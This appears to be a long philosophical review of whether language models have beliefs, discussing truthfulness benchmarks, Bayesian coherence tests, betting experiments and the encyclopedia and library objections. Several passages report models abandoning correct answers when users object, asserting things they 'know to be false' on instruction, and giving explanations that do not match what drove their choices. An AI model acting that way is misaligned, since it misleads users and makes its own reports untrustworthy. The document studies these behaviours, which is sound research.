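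Common misconceptions are the false beliefs a language model is most likely to have. In 2021, Stephanie Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular myth. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. Owain Evans, one of the test's designers, later wrote that newer models such as GPT-4 were substantially more truthful.

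Evans suggests that when a model answers without reasoning first, it does something like take a vote among the relevant texts it has learned from, giving more weight to the kinds of source that tend to be accurate. Suppose there are 11 independent texts. If each is right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, because most people believe a myth, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time. Such a vote would make the model more accurate than its typical source on most subjects, but less accurate where most sources are wrong. The resulting errors are often consistent across wordings and easy to explain from the model's training history, and in such cases Grandy would tell an interpreter to attribute a false belief.

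When a model agrees with a user's mistake, its agreement is weak evidence of what it believes. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, switches to Sydney when the user suggests it, and says Canberra again in a new conversation. It probably never believed that Sydney was the capital. But if, after agreeing with the user, it plans their tour of the capital around the Sydney Opera House, there is a stronger case that this instance, at least, has a false belief.

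Statements made in a role are the clearest examples of a model saying something false without believing it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert things "it knows to be false" when it judges them fairly harmless. That description makes sense only if the model can assert things it doesn't believe. Playing a role also doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Saeed and Razniewski had models write articles from left-leaning, conservative and neutral points of view. Word choice changed, especially on politically disputed subjects, but precision never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points between two points of view on the same topic.

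A model's overall error rate counts false beliefs together with wrong guesses and false statements made while playing a role. The error rate for its beliefs alone would be lower, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

### True by whose lights?

All of these studies compare what a model says with what people have written, so, like Davidson's interpreter, they can establish agreement more easily than truth. Models learn from Wikipedia, so when a model agrees with it, this partly shows that the model has remembered the text. If Wikipedia is wrong about something, a model scores higher by repeating the mistake than by giving the correct answer.

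The difference would be easier to see in a model trained only on old texts. A group at the University of Zurich has built a family of such models, Ranke-4B, the earliest of which was trained on texts written no later than 1913. Many astronomers then thought our galaxy was more or less the whole universe. A model trained on their books would presumably say the same, and an examiner in 1913 would have marked that answer correct.

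We should say that such a model has a false belief about the universe, if it has beliefs at all, because whether there are other galaxies doesn't depend on what anyone wrote. But the belief would be reasonable given the texts the model learned from, and under David Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter should expect only that. The model would still be right that rabbits have ears and rain is wet, so its old astronomy wouldn't make most of its beliefs false.

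Not every difference from modern books would be an error. The 1913 model should answer that there are eight planets, which is correct today. A model that had learned only from texts up to 1950 should answer nine, because astronomers discovered Pluto in 1930 and stopped calling it a planet in 2006. Pluto hardly changed in that time, so an interpreter could reasonably say that the 1950 model uses "planet" in an older sense, in which "there are nine planets" was true, just as chatbot A used "first floor" to mean the floor one flight up.

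## Tests of whether a model's answers and choices hang together

Davidson's principle of charity requires a believer to be largely consistent as well as mostly right. Researchers can test a model's consistency without knowing the right answers, by checking whether its answers fit one another and whether its choices fit its answers. Interpretationists care especially about the choices.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

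Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for changing a credence in response to evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 chance of having diabetes. It is then given the patient's blood glucose reading, which it estimates is three times as probable in someone with diabetes as in someone without. The odds of diabetes were 1 to 4, so they should become 3 to 4, which is a credence of about 0.43. If the model answers 0.8, its estimates are inconsistent, whether or not the patient has diabetes.

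Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, ran this kind of test on seven models released in 2024 and 2025, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements and asked for a one-letter answer, T for diabetic or F for not. They took the model's credence from the probabilities of the two letters. Then they revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They used the model's estimates of how probable the new measurements were with and without diabetes to calculate what the second credence should have been.

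Llama came closest, but its second credence was still typically about 24 percentage points from the calculated one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was about 50 points. In every model except GPT-4o, the second credence also predicted the real diagnosis less accurately than the first, although the model had more information by then.

This is a harsh test. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and a token's probability may be a poor measure of credence. Few people could say how probable a particular combination of age, weight and blood glucose is among diabetics either.

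A model can sometimes do better by departing from Bayes' theorem. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from the theorem. Some stayed very close to it. Others seemed to follow learned rules of thumb, and these often did better on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' initial probabilities were wrong, so exact calculation carried the errors forward. For example, if a model greatly overestimates how many healthy people have high blood glucose, it may do better by ignoring that estimate. The two halves of charity can therefore conflict, because a model that updated more consistently could end up with less accurate beliefs.

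People's probability judgments are inconsistent too. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. When they asked a model for the same probability repeatedly, its answers varied most for middling probabilities and least for those near 0 or 1, as people's do. So a few incoherent numbers can't show that models lack beliefs, unless they show that people do too. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on testing the probabilities that models state, likewise allows that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

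### Bets against their own forecasts

It is more worrying if a model doesn't act on its credences at all. Pal and colleagues asked the same models about open questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had opened after the models' training data ended. They gave each model the market's probability for the event and some money, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Most of the models could bet correctly on artificial problems such as a fair coin toss.

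If a model's credence in an event is 0.6 and the market's probability is 0.3, the model should bet that the event will happen. No model chose the side its credence favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases. Yet the models mostly kept the same side when the researchers changed the goal of the bet. Their bets weren't random, but their measured credences did not explain them.

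If the models saw the market's probability only when they came to bet, and reasonably moved towards it, that would explain smaller bets. It would not explain bets on the wrong side, because any credence between 0.3 and 0.6 still favours betting on the event.

In another test, Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong, without giving a reason. A consistent model should give up its less confident answers more readily than its confident ones. Scores ranged from −1 (the model does the opposite) to +1 (the model always does this). GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama's score on a set of short factual questions was −0.89 when the researchers measured its confidence by token probabilities, but 0.64 when they measured it by how often the model repeated an answer. At least some of the apparent incoherence depends on how researchers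 measure confidence.

### Talking models out of basic facts

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five claims that hardly anyone doubts: that two and two make four, that the earth is round, that evolution is true, that astronauts landed on the moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose each challenge based on the model's last reply, so the possible conversations formed a branching tree. In different challenges, they appealed to friendship or trust, questioned whether a model can know anything, exploited the model's earlier concessions, or criticised its way of arguing.

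The researchers counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement. All eight models they tested in October 2025 gave in on all five facts, usually within three to eight turns. In February 2026 they tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship, but philosophical arguments eventually worked on them. A typical model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, then applied this to the fact in question, and finally withdrew its claim.

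Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts are not core beliefs for the models. They use "core belief" to mean one that so many others depend on that a believer protects it even when they can't answer the argument against it. For example, a person who loses an argument with a sceptic can say, "I can't find the mistake, but two and two are still four." None of the models responded this way at the point where it gave in.

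The result is weaker than it sounds, because a model counted as failing if it gave in even once in five runs, and the paper doesn't report how often models gave in. The researchers also didn't try the same arguments on people. Some of their prompts told the model to state the falsehood without caveats, so it may have been playing along. After GPT-4o agreed that the earth is flat, for example, it described the sun as a lamp moving across the ceiling of a vast room.

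The method also relies on the models having some tendency to resolve contradictions. The researchers got a model to accept a general claim about knowledge, pointed out that this conflicted with its claim about the earth, and pressed it to resolve the conflict. A model without that tendency could have accepted the general claim and kept saying that the earth is round. These conversations are therefore better evidence that the models' commitments are unstable than that they are inconsistent at any one time.

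### The objection from instability

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. Murray Shanahan and others have noted that a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. This makes it hard to interpret the model as pursuing one set of goals based on one set of beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies, one of which is that each conversation creates a separate agent. On this view, if a user asks a model for a poem one day and a game of chess the next, the chess player wants to win and has no interest in poetry, but its moves still make sense given what it believes and wants.

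Some evidence fits this reply. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in different conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Within one conversation, the stronger models were mostly coherent. But this reply doesn't explain the diabetes results, since the models gave both credences in the same conversation. The reply also implies that beliefs are very short-lived. It would be odd if a model that says in a thousand conversations that Paris is the capital of France had a thousand unrelated beliefs.

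The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the model's unstable answers. What a model says would then differ from what it believes, and its contradictions would be evidence that it is lying, not that it has no beliefs. This is plausible when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. It is less plausible for the bets, since it is hard to see whom a model would please by betting against its own forecast. The reply is also too easy to apply after the fact, so it explains a model's behaviour only if we can say in advance what the model will take the user to want.

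Goldstein and Levinstein find better evidence of stable behaviour in coding agents. These agents break a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. An agent could hardly do this over many steps without relying on roughly the same view of what the code does. However, its goals come from the user's instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein note that current agents start each session afresh, so they don't build up a lasting set of beliefs as a person does.

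### Fragmentation and its limits

Someone who thinks beliefs can be fragmented doesn't need to explain the contradictions away. David Lewis described a case of his own in 1982. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis didn't go on to believe everything that logically follows from them.

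His explanation was that his beliefs formed separate fragments, which guided him in different situations. In one fragment the street ran east to west, in another the railway ran north to south, and in both they were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. When he put them together, he concluded that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast to southwest.

Sommer and Lombrozo's *Do Whales Have Hair?* found similar cases in two experiments with 500 and 274 people, in which individual participants held inconsistent beliefs at the same time. As the title suggests, someone may know that whales are mammals and that mammals have hair, yet say that whales have none.

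If people can have fragmented beliefs, it would be unfair to deny that a model has beliefs merely because it contradicts itself. But it is easy to take this defence too far. Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that we can make any behaviour look rational by attributing sufficiently bizarre or disordered beliefs and preferences.

Suppose we ask a model forty times which floor a museum's clock is on. If it always says the fifth floor in English and the second in French, and the directions it gives in each language match its answers, then we can explain all forty answers and predict the next one with two fragments. If its answers vary like those of the museum's chatbot C, we would need almost as many fragments as answers, and we couldn't use them to predict any others.

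When Lewis considered his three beliefs together, he revised them, which suggests another test. An interpreter could show a model its English and French answers side by side. We would expect a fragmented believer to notice the conflict, settle on one floor and then give directions to that floor in both languages. If the model agrees that the answers conflict but keeps giving both, there is less reason to attribute to it any belief about the floor.

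### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested how well we can predict a model's answers without dividing its beliefs into fragments. They assumed that a model has a single credence about each case, and checked how far it could account for the model's answers to many prompts. They used nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

The cases came from three subjects, with 500 cases in each:

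- patients who might have chronic kidney disease;
- players who might secretly be the werewolf in Werewolf, a party game of bluffing and deduction;
- pairs of conditions in social science experiments, where the question was which condition would produce the higher average result.

For every case, each model answered 16 prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | Prompts |
|---|---|
| How probable it is, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely" | 3 |
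| A plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient | 1 |
| A decision, given the probability at which to say yes | 4 |
| A decision, given the costs of the two kinds of mistake | 4 |
| Whether to accept a bet, given its payoffs | 4 |

The last three kinds pose the same problem in different words. For example, in one prompt the rule is to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. In another, missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, a bet wins 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 point otherwise. Anyone who only cares about the average outcome should say yes to all three when their credence is above 20 per cent, and no when it is below.

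For each yes-or-no prompt, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

Here *z* is the hidden credence, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The two other numbers depend on the prompt and together determine the credence at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The slope, β, also determines how sharply the model switches from no to yes around that point. Since β has to be positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. This prevents the credence from affecting the answers in a way that no one would recognise as a belief.

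If the switching point is 0.2, the formula gives these chances of a yes:

| Credence | Chance of yes with a slope of 2 | Chance of yes with a slope of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 94% | almost 100% |

A model with the steeper slope behaves almost as if it applied a fixed rule to its credence, while one with the gentler slope departs from such a rule much more often.

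Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas to some of the cases and tested them on others. In one test, they inferred the credence from a model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. In another, they used the decisions to predict the answers about probability. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and calculated how often the prediction put each pair in the right order. This measure, called concordance, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

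The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They answered yes more often as the inferred credence rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

Giving each model two hidden numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference. If a model had used one credence for talking about probability and an unrelated one for betting, the second number should have helped. At least on these tasks, the models showed no sign of having beliefs fragmented in this way.

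**Predicting new kinds of decision.** A formula fitted separately to each prompt can hide some inconsistency. Suppose a model says a patient is 60 per cent likely to be sick but refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 if not. By the model's own estimate, the bet is worth taking. If the model always refuses such bets, the fitted formula will predict the refusals correctly, even though they conflict with the model's stated probability.

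Smolin and Wilder therefore tried a harder test, taking the switching point from the instructions instead of fitting it. They fitted the rest of the formula to two wordings of the decision and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three subjects, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the rankings remained close to perfect, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The weaker models became much harder to predict.

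They also compared each model's switching points with the ones in its instructions. The strongest model followed its instructions most closely. Weaker models often switched at different points depending on the wording, and many needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. The higher threshold for bets could reflect a dislike of gambling, which isn't necessarily irrational, but the strongest models showed little sign of it.

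For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This is useful because researchers usually can't ask 16 questions about everything. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

These results look very different from those of Pal and colleagues, for several likely reasons. The best models were newer, and the models were prompted to reason before each answer instead of giving only a single letter. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that models updated their credences poorly when they answered without reasoning. Inferring a credence from many answers allows for noise in each one, whereas comparing one forecast directly with one bet counts any noise as inconsistency.

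### Predictable choices, unreliable reasons

A model's choices can be predictable even when its explanations don't identify what those choices depend on. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four features, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on every feature, so every choice required a trade-off. The models also had to name the feature that mattered most to their choice.

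The researchers used a model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each feature. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 0.5. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, and otherwise equal to the alternative, it gains 1.5 and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.5. The model should therefore usually choose A, and efficacy is the feature behind the choice.

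These weights predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. Treating all the features as equally important was 11 per cent less accurate. But the feature that a model named as most important matched the one behind its choice only 61.0 per cent of the time. In some of these mismatches, two features mattered almost equally. In the quarter of cases with the clearest leading feature, models named a different one only 11 per cent of the time.

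Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 mismatches from three tests in which they removed one feature at a time. Removing the feature identified from the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2 per cent of them, while removing the feature named in the model's explanation changed it in only 36.0 per cent. In these cases, the past choices were better evidence of what affected the model's choice than its explanation was.

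They call what they found "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism. They use the term cautiously, for tendencies that hold within one kind of decision and that models can only partly put into words. It's also debatable whether the weights are beliefs. A model that gives efficacy a high weight may believe that efficacy does most for patients' health, or it may just care more about efficacy.

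This study used fairly small models, such as GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-5.6 Terra. But it wouldn't be surprising if models were better at reporting how likely they think something is than at reporting the reasons for their choices. People often have trouble reporting their reasons too.

### What successful prediction leaves open

A simple kidney disease calculator might add up points for age, weight and blood pressure, turn the total into a probability, and compare this with a threshold the user enters. One hidden number would perfectly predict all its answers, yet few people would say the calculator believes a patient is sick.

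An interpretationist can answer that the calculator, like Davidson's flight computer, works on only one subject, while the same formula predicts a capable model's decisions about patients, werewolves and experiments. But that breadth is a further fact about the model, which a high concordance score doesn't establish.

The tasks of Smolin and Wilder are also narrow in some ways. Each decision is a single yes or no about a case described in the prompt. The instructions usually specify the goal, so the tests reveal little about whether the model has desires of its own. The tests don't show whether a model would stick to its view of a patient through a long consultation, and they don't measure standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. They also don't show that the credences are accurate, because they compare a model's answers only with each other.

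Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A representationalist, for instance, would want to know whether some internal state functions as the hidden number. The experiment doesn't settle this, but researchers can use its results to look for such a state, which should rise and fall with the inferred credence and, when altered, change all 16 answers in the expected directions.

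### Whether a model ought to be consistent

Before we can call an inconsistent model irrational, we have to know whether the rules of rationality apply to it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a thinker who breaks these rules from something "arational", to which they don't apply. A toaster, for example, is arational, so we don't criticise it the way we criticise people who contradict themselves.

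Hofweber and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how developers trained the model. A belief is supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective. Imagining is different, because there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are a chef when you aren't. A false representation that helps a model predict text does everything that pretraining selected it to do, so it isn't defective. The training text also contradicts itself constantly, and a model that learned it perfectly would reproduce the contradictions. They conclude that models with only this training are generally arational.

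Posttraining that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the model's states the function of being true, much as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so such a model ought to avoid them. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. But a child's teachers are sometimes wrong too, and we still expect the child to be consistent.

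The same reasoning applies to credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure a model's credence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", ignoring every other reply. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This definition allows a model to have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't.

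The philosopher James Joyce argued that a system that aims at truth should not have such credences. We can score credences by adding up their squared distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Whether or not it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that credences that break the rules of probability can always be improved in this way.

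Hofweber and colleagues don't think the rules for updating credences apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive. This seems too strict. If a user tells a model that a patient's test came back positive, the report is evidence for the model much as it would be for a doctor who read it in an e-mail. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise hold that models update their beliefs within a conversation, even though their weights don't change.

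A model can also conform to a rule without being subject to it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models come closer to updating as the theorem requires, though Hofweber and colleagues hold that most such models have no beliefs to update. Presumably they become more coherent because much of the text they learn to predict comes from people who are trying to make sense.

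When a model that has had both kinds of training contradicts itself, this may show that it failed to be consistent or that it learned inconsistent text well, and it can be hard to tell which. The difference would matter little to Davidson, since on his view a system that falls well short of consistency has no beliefs to criticise.

### Which models are consistent enough

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question several times. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) did this with questions chosen so that contradictory answers could not be explained by ambiguity or indifference. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had trained further on narrow data, usually to study a particular trait, often did. These models took incompatible positions on subjects such as AI safety and their own ability to introspect. This is a reason to be careful with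 experiments that implant false facts by further training, since such training might also make a model less coherent than the ones people normally use.

Davidson never said how consistent a believer has to be, and people would fail any very strict standard. The best models of 2026 seem consistent enough to meet a reasonable one when they answer clear questions or make single decisions, especially if they can reason first. Small models such as Gemma 3 4B, and many narrowly trained ones, don't clearly meet it even in those cases. It is less clear that the best models meet it in long conversations or under sustained argument, when they may abandon a claim as basic as that the earth is round. An interpreter can reasonably attribute beliefs to such a model at the start of a conversation and become less sure of those attributions as it goes on.

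## Arguments that models are encyclopedias or characters, not believers

Some sceptics about machine belief accept that language models give largely true and fairly consistent answers. They think the answers show what a model contains, or which character it is presenting, and that neither amounts to belief. Nobody thinks a good reference book believes anything, even though its statements are mostly true and anyone who knows how it is organised can predict what they will find in it.

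### Shanahan's encyclopedia

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Because he is often wrong about such things, she also asks BOT, a simple chatbot, and gets the same answer. She might naturally say that both of them knew the answer.

Shanahan argues that Alice has really asked BOT which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. In the same way, the model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first answer is about a real event and the second is about a novel, but in both cases the model only predicts words. He thinks knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, knowing that "little" is likely to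 follow "Twinkle, twinkle" doesn't give someone knowledge of any fact about the world.

Shanahan accepts that a model stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is would be a figure of speech. A person, unlike an encyclopedia, can check whether they are right about where Burundi is, for instance by looking at a map or asking someone who has been there. A bare model, meaning the network without any other software, can't compare its words with anything outside them. Shanahan holds that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in response to evidence from the world.

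One of his supporting claims now looks too strong. He wrote that a model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether its word sequences are true, but later probing experiments found activations that separate true statements from false ones on many subjects, though the separation wasn't always stable. A model that completes the sentence about Frodo will also say, if asked, that Frodo never existed. His main argument still holds, because an encyclopedia that printed every known falsehood in red still couldn't detect a mistake its editors had missed.

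### Models that can check

Shanahan allows that larger systems could be different. He considers one that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its own weights to match, using the method of Meng and colleagues. He also imagines a system that forms hypotheses about a photograph, checks them (perhaps by asking a person), and learns from the result. He says it would be "less problematic" to talk about the beliefs of such a system.

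He was more doubtful about the image models of the time, which had only learned which words tend to go with which pictures. Such a model may report a dog because the picture shows a kennel. The robot system SayCan did not persuade him either, because its language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge, while a separate part worked out whether a sponge was available.

The coding agents of 2026 are a better test. Suppose an agent says that a newly written function returns dates in order, then runs a test and finds that it doesn't. The agent corrects its description, looks for the cause and repairs the function. Its training data couldn't have settled the question, because the function didn't exist when the data was collected. This looks like the ability Shanahan asked for, to revise in the light of evidence.

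The revision lasts only as long as the agent's record of it. The weights stay the same, so in a new session without notes the agent may make the same mistake again. On Shanahan's conditions, the believer would therefore be the whole system of model, tools and notes, and the clearest examples of its beliefs would be about its current task. It is less clear whether the agent has a belief about where Burundi is if it answers from its weights and never looks it up. But it could look it up, and most people who know where Burundi is have never checked either.

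In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that even a chatbot without tools can revise its beliefs. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. It was 99.9 per cent confident that a marble picked at random was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to 0. They also note that being told something is a way of getting evidence, and that anyone who doubts one report can ask for another.

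Cappelen and Dever are right about testimony, which is how most people learned about Burundi. The marbles example is weaker evidence. Its answer follows from the description, so ChatGPT had to reason but had nothing to check. Cappelen and Dever add that dogmatic people often fail to revise their beliefs, yet still count as having beliefs. But Shanahan requires only the ability to revise, and even a very dogmatic man stops believing he is on time for the bus when he sees it leave.

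### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors describe language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which transmits what people have already said. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, which adds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

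Models constantly produce sentences nobody has written before, which is an obvious difficulty for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the view against this objection. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because of its causal connection to something a person wrote, even if the wind blew the page into a faulty copier. A program that picked words at random from a library might also produce that sentence. Each word would keep its meaning, but the sentence as a whole would be a fluke, like letters formed by windblown sand.

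A program that swaps the names in existing sentences might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false and may never have appeared before, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar on a much larger scale. Models produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and they would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

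This defence also means that false statements don't count against the library view, because recombining true sentences can produce a false one that no author wrote and nobody, including the model, believes.

New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, played a role in the Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if nobody had ever used it for him before, it can't have inherited this reference from earlier uses, as a photocopied "Shakespeare" does. On a standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular individual, but the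 library view denies that models have intentions.

Perhaps the intention belongs to a person instead. It could come from the people who rated the model's answers in posttraining, but a model without that training could probably do the task too. The developers might have intended the model's words to have their normal meanings, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to report temperatures. But then if another team built an identical model only to measure the probability of sentences, the names it produced would be meaningless, which seems odd. The user might have intended the name to refer to whoever the text described, but the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had generated the prompt.

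Lederman and Mahowald think the library view does best if it explains the meaning of a model's text by appeal to the reader, but this counts too many things as meaningful. Suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak happened to sound like "rain". An English speaker could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog would not have said anything in English.

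The Robespierre example is less decisive than it looks. Apart from the name, the description uses existing words, so a reader could treat "Marion Starlight" as short for "the person these sentences describe". It's also unclear whether GPT-4 had chosen anyone when it began. In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds noted that a chatbot playing twenty questions may not have chosen an object when it says it is thinking of one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may reveal a different object that fits all its earlier replies. If GPT-4 would sometimes have revealed Marion Starlight to be Saint-Just, who also sat on the Committee and died on the same day as Robespierre, it's doubtful that it had intended the name to refer to Robespierre.

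Their other example is stronger. A model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have referred to the parts earlier, because they didn't exist. Coding agents now do something similar all the time when they write and name new functions, then discuss them by name.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases are some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, as interpretationists understand them. They also have some sympathy for a defender of the library view who accepts that most of what models write is meaningful but denies that the new names refer to anything. This denial is harder to accept for the coding agent, because if it reports that a function it wrote an hour ago fails on empty files, a programmer can check whether this is true of that function.

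### What an inconsistent encyclopedia lacks

LLMpedia's two articles on Donald Davidson give him birthdays five months apart. In a printed encyclopedia, such a contradiction would remain until an editor noticed it, without affecting any other entry. A person who half-remembered both dates could realise that one must be wrong, look it up, or act on the wrong date. We can therefore test whether a model is more like the encyclopedia or the person by checking whether what it says about one thing affects what else it says and does.

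The clearest difference between models and encyclopedias is that models draw consequences from claims. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model may well say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. If it then makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. A misprint in an encyclopedia doesn't spread to other entries. But models sometimes fail to draw consequences, and then they do resemble a book with poor cross-references. Some can name a celebrity's mother but not the mother's famous child, and some models edited to change a fact give the new answer to only one form of the question.

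The evidence about revision is mixed. Sokol and colleagues talked models out of the claim that the earth is round partly by pointing out conflicts, which the models then tried to resolve, as a book could not. But a believer should revise in response to good reasons, and the models also revised in response to bad ones. As for action, a single inferred credence predicts the best models' decisions well, though several older models often bet against their own forecasts.

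The comparison with an encyclopedia therefore fits a file of weights on a disk much better than it fits a running model. Even for the file, it proves less than it seems to, because Chalmers still has his belief about Paris while he is asleep and the belief is inactive.

### Do the words mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the sentences a language model produces have no meaning. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models don't have such intentions. If so, none of a model's sentences is literally true or false, and no two of them contradict each other.

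Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example in which a woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" means here. They extend this to all words, because sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and a speaker has to be using one set of conventions rather than another. If Sita says there is something in the boot, she may mean part of a car or a piece of footwear, depending on which variety of English she is speaking. The intentions can be implicit, so speakers don't have to think about conventions whenever they speak.

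For the second premise, they argue that a network gives "bat" the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial list. Attention then adds information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bat" after "The vampire" will differ from the one after "The cricketer picked up his". The list therefore often does contain information about which kind of bat is meant, though this doesn't prove that models have intentions.

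A better argument is that models choose tokens partly at random. When Sita tells someone how to get to New York University, she already believes that a certain train goes there, and she chooses among different ways of saying so. A model may instead choose between tokens that lead to incompatible answers, such as "March" and "August". If it picks one more or less at random, it is hard to say that it meant to report either month. But a capable model's answers to most everyday questions vary in wording and hardly at all in content, so the argument doesn't show that models never mean anything.

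Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models respond to statistics, not meaning. But Davidson would say much the same about people. Someone who has only ever met "cogs" and calls them "dogs" could have a brain just like that of someone who has met dogs, yet both mean something by the word. The imagined community shows only that meaning depends partly on history, which most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's opponents already believe.

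They accept that people can learn a lot from chatbots. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat can, the reader assumes that "bat" means the animal because that makes the reply relevant. On their view, the reader is pretending that a competent speaker wrote the reply, as we might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. If so, accuracy figures for language models measure how often this pretence leads us to something true.

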